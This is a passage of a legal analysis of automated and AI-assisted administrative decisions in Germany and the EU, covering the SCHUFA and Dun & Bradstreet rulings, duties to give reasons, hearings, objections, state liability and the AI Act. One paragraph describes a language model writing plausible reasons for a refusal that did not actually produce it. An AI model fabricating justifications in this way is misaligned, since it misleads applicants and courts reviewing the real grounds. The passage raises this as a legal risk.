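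SCHUFA argued that it only prepared a decision that the bank then made, but the Court treated the score as the automated decision. It read the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. Otherwise, the applicant would have been left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it was produced, would not have counted as having made a decision.

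In a town hall, the same authority usually operates the software and makes the decision, so this gap is smaller. The better view is that an office whose staff nearly always adopt the ranking still needs an authorisation with safeguards, although one could argue that the judgment does not apply there. It would be odd if an authority could avoid Article 22 with an employee's signature when a bank cannot do so by having an employee approve the score. German law leads to a similar result for a different reason, since an official who signs without considering the alternatives has not exercised her discretion. This is hard to prove, because the file looks the same whether or not she considered them.

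Studies of how far officials defer to software have had mixed results. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. This looks like deference, but staff would also make few changes if the program were accurate.

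Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. The participants, who included 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, which counts against the idea that people place special trust in machines. The result does not show that officials check the advice, since they may trust human experts too much as well, and participants in an experiment do not face the backlog of a real office.

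For Germany, even the extent of AI support is hard to determine. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), counted 179 entries in the federal register of AI systems in February 2025. The Federal Environment Agency had 48 of them and the Federal Employment Agency 15. The largest fields were energy and environment (63) and research (60), ahead of public administration (32) and labour and social affairs (20). Some systems were evidently counted in more than one field. Many of them probably have little to do with decisions about individuals. The register records each system's purpose, status and approach to risk, but not how often officials reject its recommendations.

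It also covers only federal systems, while states and municipalities make most of the decisions that citizens encounter. The same paper cites a survey commissioned by Google in which 53% of the administrative staff questioned used AI to write reports and documents. A draft can influence an official as much as a score can, particularly if it makes one result look obvious.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

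Bavaria's guide for authorities, *KI Leitfaden Behoerden 2025* (Freistaat Bayern, 2025), reports that AI systems achieved high quality compared with manual processing and treats this as a reason to automate more. A comparison of discretionary decisions would have to include unusual cases. A state could have officials and software decide 200 closed files afresh, then ask administrative judges to look for errors of discretion without knowing whether an official or the software had decided each file. It could then change irrelevant details, such as an applicant's name, and see whether the results changed.

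The authority should test separately whether officials defer to the software. It could, for example, plant 20 wrong recommendations among 200 real ones. If officials correct 18 of them, their signature is a safeguard, but if they correct only three, the software is in effect deciding, and the authority should treat the procedure as automated under Article 22. Counting successful lawsuits would be a poor substitute, because many people who receive a bad decision never sue.

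Such tests could show whether Herrmann is right to promise better decisions or the judges are right to doubt the technology. Good results would also remove most of Martini's reason for not letting software exercise discretion, provided the law still protected unusual cases. They would not persuade Löw, who regards weighing as a human task by definition, or resolve Mund's objection about fair procedure. Bavaria has not yet chosen the first field for automated discretion, so it could still run the tests before any citizen receives such a decision.

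## Reasons, human review and liability

Someone who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know the grounds for it. §39 of the Administrative Procedure Act therefore requires authorities to attach a statement of reasons to every written or electronic administrative act. The statement must give the main facts and legal grounds for the decision. For a discretionary decision, it should also give the considerations that guided the authority.

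An authority need not explain an approval that affects nobody else's rights. Under paragraph 2 no. 3, it may also omit reasons when it issues similar acts in large numbers or uses automatic equipment, but only if the circumstances of the individual case do not call for reasons. This exception made sense when adding individual text to a computer printout was laborious. Software can now do this for every notice with almost no effort, and a refusal that departs from what the applicant stated will nearly always call for individual reasons. Book X of the Social Code has the same exception but, unlike the general Act, lets people demand written reasons within a year.

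### The hearing before the decision

Under §28, an authority that wants to interfere with someone's rights must first let that person comment on the relevant facts. The Federal Administrative Court applies this rule only where the authority takes something away, so a person whose application is rejected usually has no right to a hearing. Many scholars disagree with the Court.

Like the rule on reasons, §28(2) no. 4 contains an exception. The authority may skip the hearing for similar acts in large numbers and for acts issued "with the help of" automatic equipment, but only if the individual case does not call for one. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers full automation. One can argue that it does, because a fully automated act is also issued with the help of a machine and because parliament left §28 unchanged in 2016 when it amended §24 in the same reform. However, lawmakers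 wrote the exception for partly automated acts, and §35a uses different wording, "entirely by" automatic equipment.

The narrower reading fits the purpose of the hearing better. §24 requires an authority to consider unusual facts, but this duty is of little use if the authority never asks for them. In practice the two readings may lead to similar results, because even the wider one requires a hearing when the individual case calls for it.

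The penalties for ignoring these rules are mild. An authority can supply missing reasons or a missing hearing until the last court that examines the facts has finished. A court will also not annul a decision for such a defect alone if it obviously did not affect the result, as is often true of bound decisions.

### Influential factors and legal grounds

A rule-based system can print the condition that an applicant failed to meet. For a learning system, explanation tools can at best estimate which inputs influenced the result most, and different tools may produce different lists for the same decision. In a legal justification, by contrast, the authority names a condition in the statute, states the facts it found, and explains why they do or do not meet the condition.

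Suppose a statute grants a rent allowance to people who live alone on less than €2,000 a month. Support from relatives counts as income, but loans do not. A woman earns €1,850 a month and receives another €250 a month from her mother. She applies for the allowance, and the authority rejects her application.

| Usable statement of reasons | Unusable statement of reasons |
|---|---|
| Your monthly income is €2,100, which is above the limit of €2,000. | Your application scored 0.31. Approval requires a score of 0.50. |
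| We counted your wage of €1,850 and your mother's transfers of €250. | The most influential factors were incoming transfers, length of tenancy and number of bank accounts. |
| We treated the transfers as support because you sent us no loan agreement. | Incoming transfers lowered your score the most. |

With the usable statement, she knows what to do, such as sending the loan agreement if the money is a loan. The unusable statement may describe the software accurately, but it names no condition that she fails to meet. It also shows that the length of her tenancy affected the result. Since the statute does not make that relevant, her lawyer could use the list as evidence against the decision.

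A language model could write usable reasons for refusing her the allowance even if those reasons did not lead to the refusal. §39 requires the authority to state the grounds that actually led to the decision. If the authority has no discretion, the damage is limited, because the court checks for itself whether she is entitled to the allowance. If it has discretion, the court reviews the authority's reasoning, and if software invented that reasoning afterwards, the court is not reviewing the actual grounds for the decision. An authority can reduce this risk by using the learning system only to read documents and sort the transfers, and applying written rules to decide each condition.

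### Martini's controls for the state and for companies

In his 2019 report for the consumer federation vzbv, Martini notes that the state must already give reasons under §39, whereas private parties generally do not have to reveal why they refuse a contract. He would therefore require companies to give reasons only for sensitive decisions where the typical errors of algorithms, such as mistaking a correlation for a cause, could do serious harm. He suggests §39 as a model for what those reasons should contain.

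Martini's proposals for companies and authorities differ most before software is deployed. He thinks a general approval procedure would burden companies too much, and would reserve it for dangerous products such as care robots and a few other sensitive uses. But he considers prior approval appropriate for software that authorities use to examine and distribute benefits, including university places, welfare payments and subsidies. This would add a check to §35a, under which the lawmaker permits a type of decision but nobody has to examine the program that will make it. Germany could also introduce prior approval more easily for authorities, because EU data protection law largely prevents member states from requiring it for companies' data processing but leaves them more room in the public sector.

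He also wants operators of sensitive software to assess its effects on health and property as well as on data protection, and to publish the results. The duty he proposes to label algorithms would apply even if a human makes the final decision, and operators would also have to explain how the software works. He finds this particularly important where people have no choice, and cites Austria's plan to score unemployed people before deciding what support to give them.

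Martini would have operators keep checking the software's results while it is in use, much as factory operators have continuing duties under pollution law. They should run a risk management system and name a person responsible for it, comparable to an insurer's actuary. Signs of an error could then trigger a human check. Separate control algorithms would search the results for suspicious patterns such as discrimination. Supervisory authorities would have access to the system in use, including its training data, and operators would keep logs so that others can reconstruct what happened.

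He designed these duties mainly for companies, but most of them also suit a benefits office. In an overview at the end of the report, he applies them to eleven kinds of software. Software the state uses to prevent or prosecute crime would be subject to nearly all of them, including prior approval and the duty to give reasons. Software that selects job applicants would not need prior approval. Only companies would face legal warnings from competitors, since a police force has no competitors.

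Martini rejects a single national agency for algorithms because the states carry out most federal laws and EU law protects the independence of the data protection authorities. He instead proposes a federal support unit whose technical experts would assist the existing supervisory authorities.

### Secrecy, cost and the limits of explanation

Companies object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. Martini accepts this for source code and would not require them to publish it. Supervisors could inspect it confidentially, and courts could examine it without showing it to the other side. The objection is weak when a public authority uses the software. The woman in the example needs to know how the office counted her income, and telling her reveals nothing about the supplier's code. The authority can also secure access for inspectors in its purchase contract.

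Confidential inspection also helps prevent gaming. If a tax office published its criteria for selecting returns to check, some taxpayers would adjust their returns to avoid being selected. An outside inspector can test the criteria without making them public. Secrecy can be justified only for the choice of whom to check, because the conditions for receiving a benefit are in the statute and people are supposed to arrange their affairs to meet them.

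Martini admits that regulation could make some learning systems uneconomic, so he would adjust the duties to the risk. He would look mainly at how deeply an application affects fundamental rights. The number of users is a poor measure of risk on its own, since millions of people use a calculator app safely, while 80 robots that transport chemicals can be very dangerous. He would also relax the duties for operators who reduce the risk themselves, for example by anonymising data. This is sensible for companies, but an authority that finds it too expensive to give reasons and keep logs should probably not automate the decision, because it owes the citizen a lawful procedure whatever the savings.

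He also concedes that it is extremely difficult to obtain reasons from machine learning, so he relies partly on supervisors to check whether the model's assumptions are statistically valid and whether it uses only permissible criteria. He rejects an individual right to reasonable inferences against companies because he thinks value judgements are hard to verify and supervisors are better at testing models. This argument does not apply to the state, because an applicant is entitled to a lawful decision in her own case, and a model that is valid on average can still get that case wrong.

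### The objection procedure

A person who disagrees with a decision can usually file an objection within a month. The authority then reconsiders, and if it stands by its decision, the next higher authority normally rules on the objection. The reviewer examines whether the decision was sensible as well as lawful, and so weighs a discretionary case in full a second time. The Code of Administrative Court Procedure requires reasons for the decision on the objection, with no exception for decisions issued using automatic equipment.

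Martini and Nink asked in 2018 how far software may also take over the objection stage. The decision on an objection is an administrative act, so a legislature could in principle authorise its automation. But their doubts about software applying open legal terms favour a human reviewer, since people often object because they think the authority misjudged such a term. A fully automated objection procedure would also leave citizens without the reassessment by an official that Martini and Nink find missing from §35a.

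Automated review by a rule-based program is also pointless in practice unless the objection adds a fact, because the program would otherwise repeat its result. If the objection does add one, software could safely grant it, for example after the woman uploads her loan agreement. A second, independently built system might also find errors that the first one missed. But an official should read an objection before the authority rejects it, because the only remedy after that is a lawsuit.

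In many cases there is no objection procedure. Bavaria abolished it in most fields in 2007, including building permits, so if software refuses a permit there, the applicant may have to sue to have a human review the decision.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

A successful objection may come too late to prevent harm. If the woman loses her flat while she waits for the allowance, she can claim damages under §839 of the Civil Code, which makes an official liable for deliberately or negligently breaching a duty owed to the injured person. Article 34 of the Basic Law transfers the liability to the state. If the official was only negligent, she must in principle first seek compensation from anyone else who may be liable. She loses her claim if she culpably failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the damage.

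The fault requirement is hard to apply to software, because a program cannot be negligent and no official worked on the claimant's case. She therefore has to look for an earlier mistake by the people who bought, configured or supervised the program. The courts make this a little easier by not requiring her to identify the individual official and by counting poor organisation as fault. An authority that installs an update without testing it would probably be liable. But a learning system can make an error that nobody foresaw despite careful testing. Even where someone was careless, the authority holds the evidence.

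Long before authorities used AI, Germany's State Liability Act of 1981 treated the failure of a technical device as a breach of duty if the state let the device exercise public power in place of people and the same failure by a person would have been a breach. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the Act down in 1982 because the federation had no power to pass it. The federation gained that power in 1994 but has not passed a new act. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice accepted liability for traffic lights that showed green in crossing directions at the same time, but it could rely on a statute of North Rhine-Westphalia that does not require fault.

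In 2019, Martini proposed making it easier for people harmed by software in general to prove their claims, as the law already does for patients and buyers of defective products. An injured person would only have to show facts that make it more likely than not that the program used impermissible criteria. The operator would then have to rebut this with logs or evidence of proper supervision. He would limit strict liability, which requires no fault, to uses that threaten especially serious harm, above all to life and health. In his overview, people affected by police software would accordingly benefit from easier proof but not from strict liability.

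In 2021, Martini wrote with Hannah Ruschemeier and Jonathan Hain about the state's liability for automated decisions. The proof rules of 2019 would help citizens considerably here, because only the authority has the logs, but not where the authority can show that everyone was careful. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Gefährdungshaftung im öffentlichen Recht*, a doctoral thesis accepted in Düsseldorf in 2021, Pauli argues that public law needs a special rule of strict liability for AI. For wrong administrative decisions, the formula of 1981 seems the better starting point, because it compares the machine with an official and does not require deciding whether software is inherently dangerous.

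Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can already claim damages for unlawful data processing, and the authority has to prove that it was not responsible. This could cover a refusal based on someone else's tax debt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes claims easier to prove, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not cover purely financial losses such as a missing allowance.

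### The right to an explanation in EU law

Martini also wrote in 2019 that the GDPR contained no sufficiently clear duty to explain individual decisions. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but he thought this applied only to people who had already used their right to state their point of view. The EU Court of Justice has since interpreted the Regulation more generously.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to learn which procedure and principles the operator actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

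For the rent allowance, such an explanation might be that the applicant would have succeeded without her mother's transfers. That is useful but does not explain why the office counted the transfers as income, so the authority still owes her the legal grounds under §39. The judgment helps most where German law excuses an authority from giving reasons, provided the decision falls under Article 22.

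The credit agency had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that Austria could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. It required operators in such cases to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. This procedure is very similar to the confidential inspection Martini had proposed.

The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap Martini saw in rules for decision support. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. This right applies even if an official made the decision on the basis of the system's output. Other provisions resemble Martini's 2019 list. They require risk management, suitable training data, logs and human oversight, and public bodies must assess the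 effects on fundamental rights. The Act does not require a state authority to approve each benefits program before use.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that evaluates whether people are entitled to essential public benefits or decides on admission to education, but not AI that decides on building permits or market pitches. Simple rule-based programs generally do not count as AI, so the Act would not help if such a program confused someone with a namesake.

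The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Since the right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, it will presumably have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, someone who is refused a benefit by an official following a software recommendation has to rely mainly on §39, which entitles them to the legal grounds for the decision but not to an explanation of the software's role in it.
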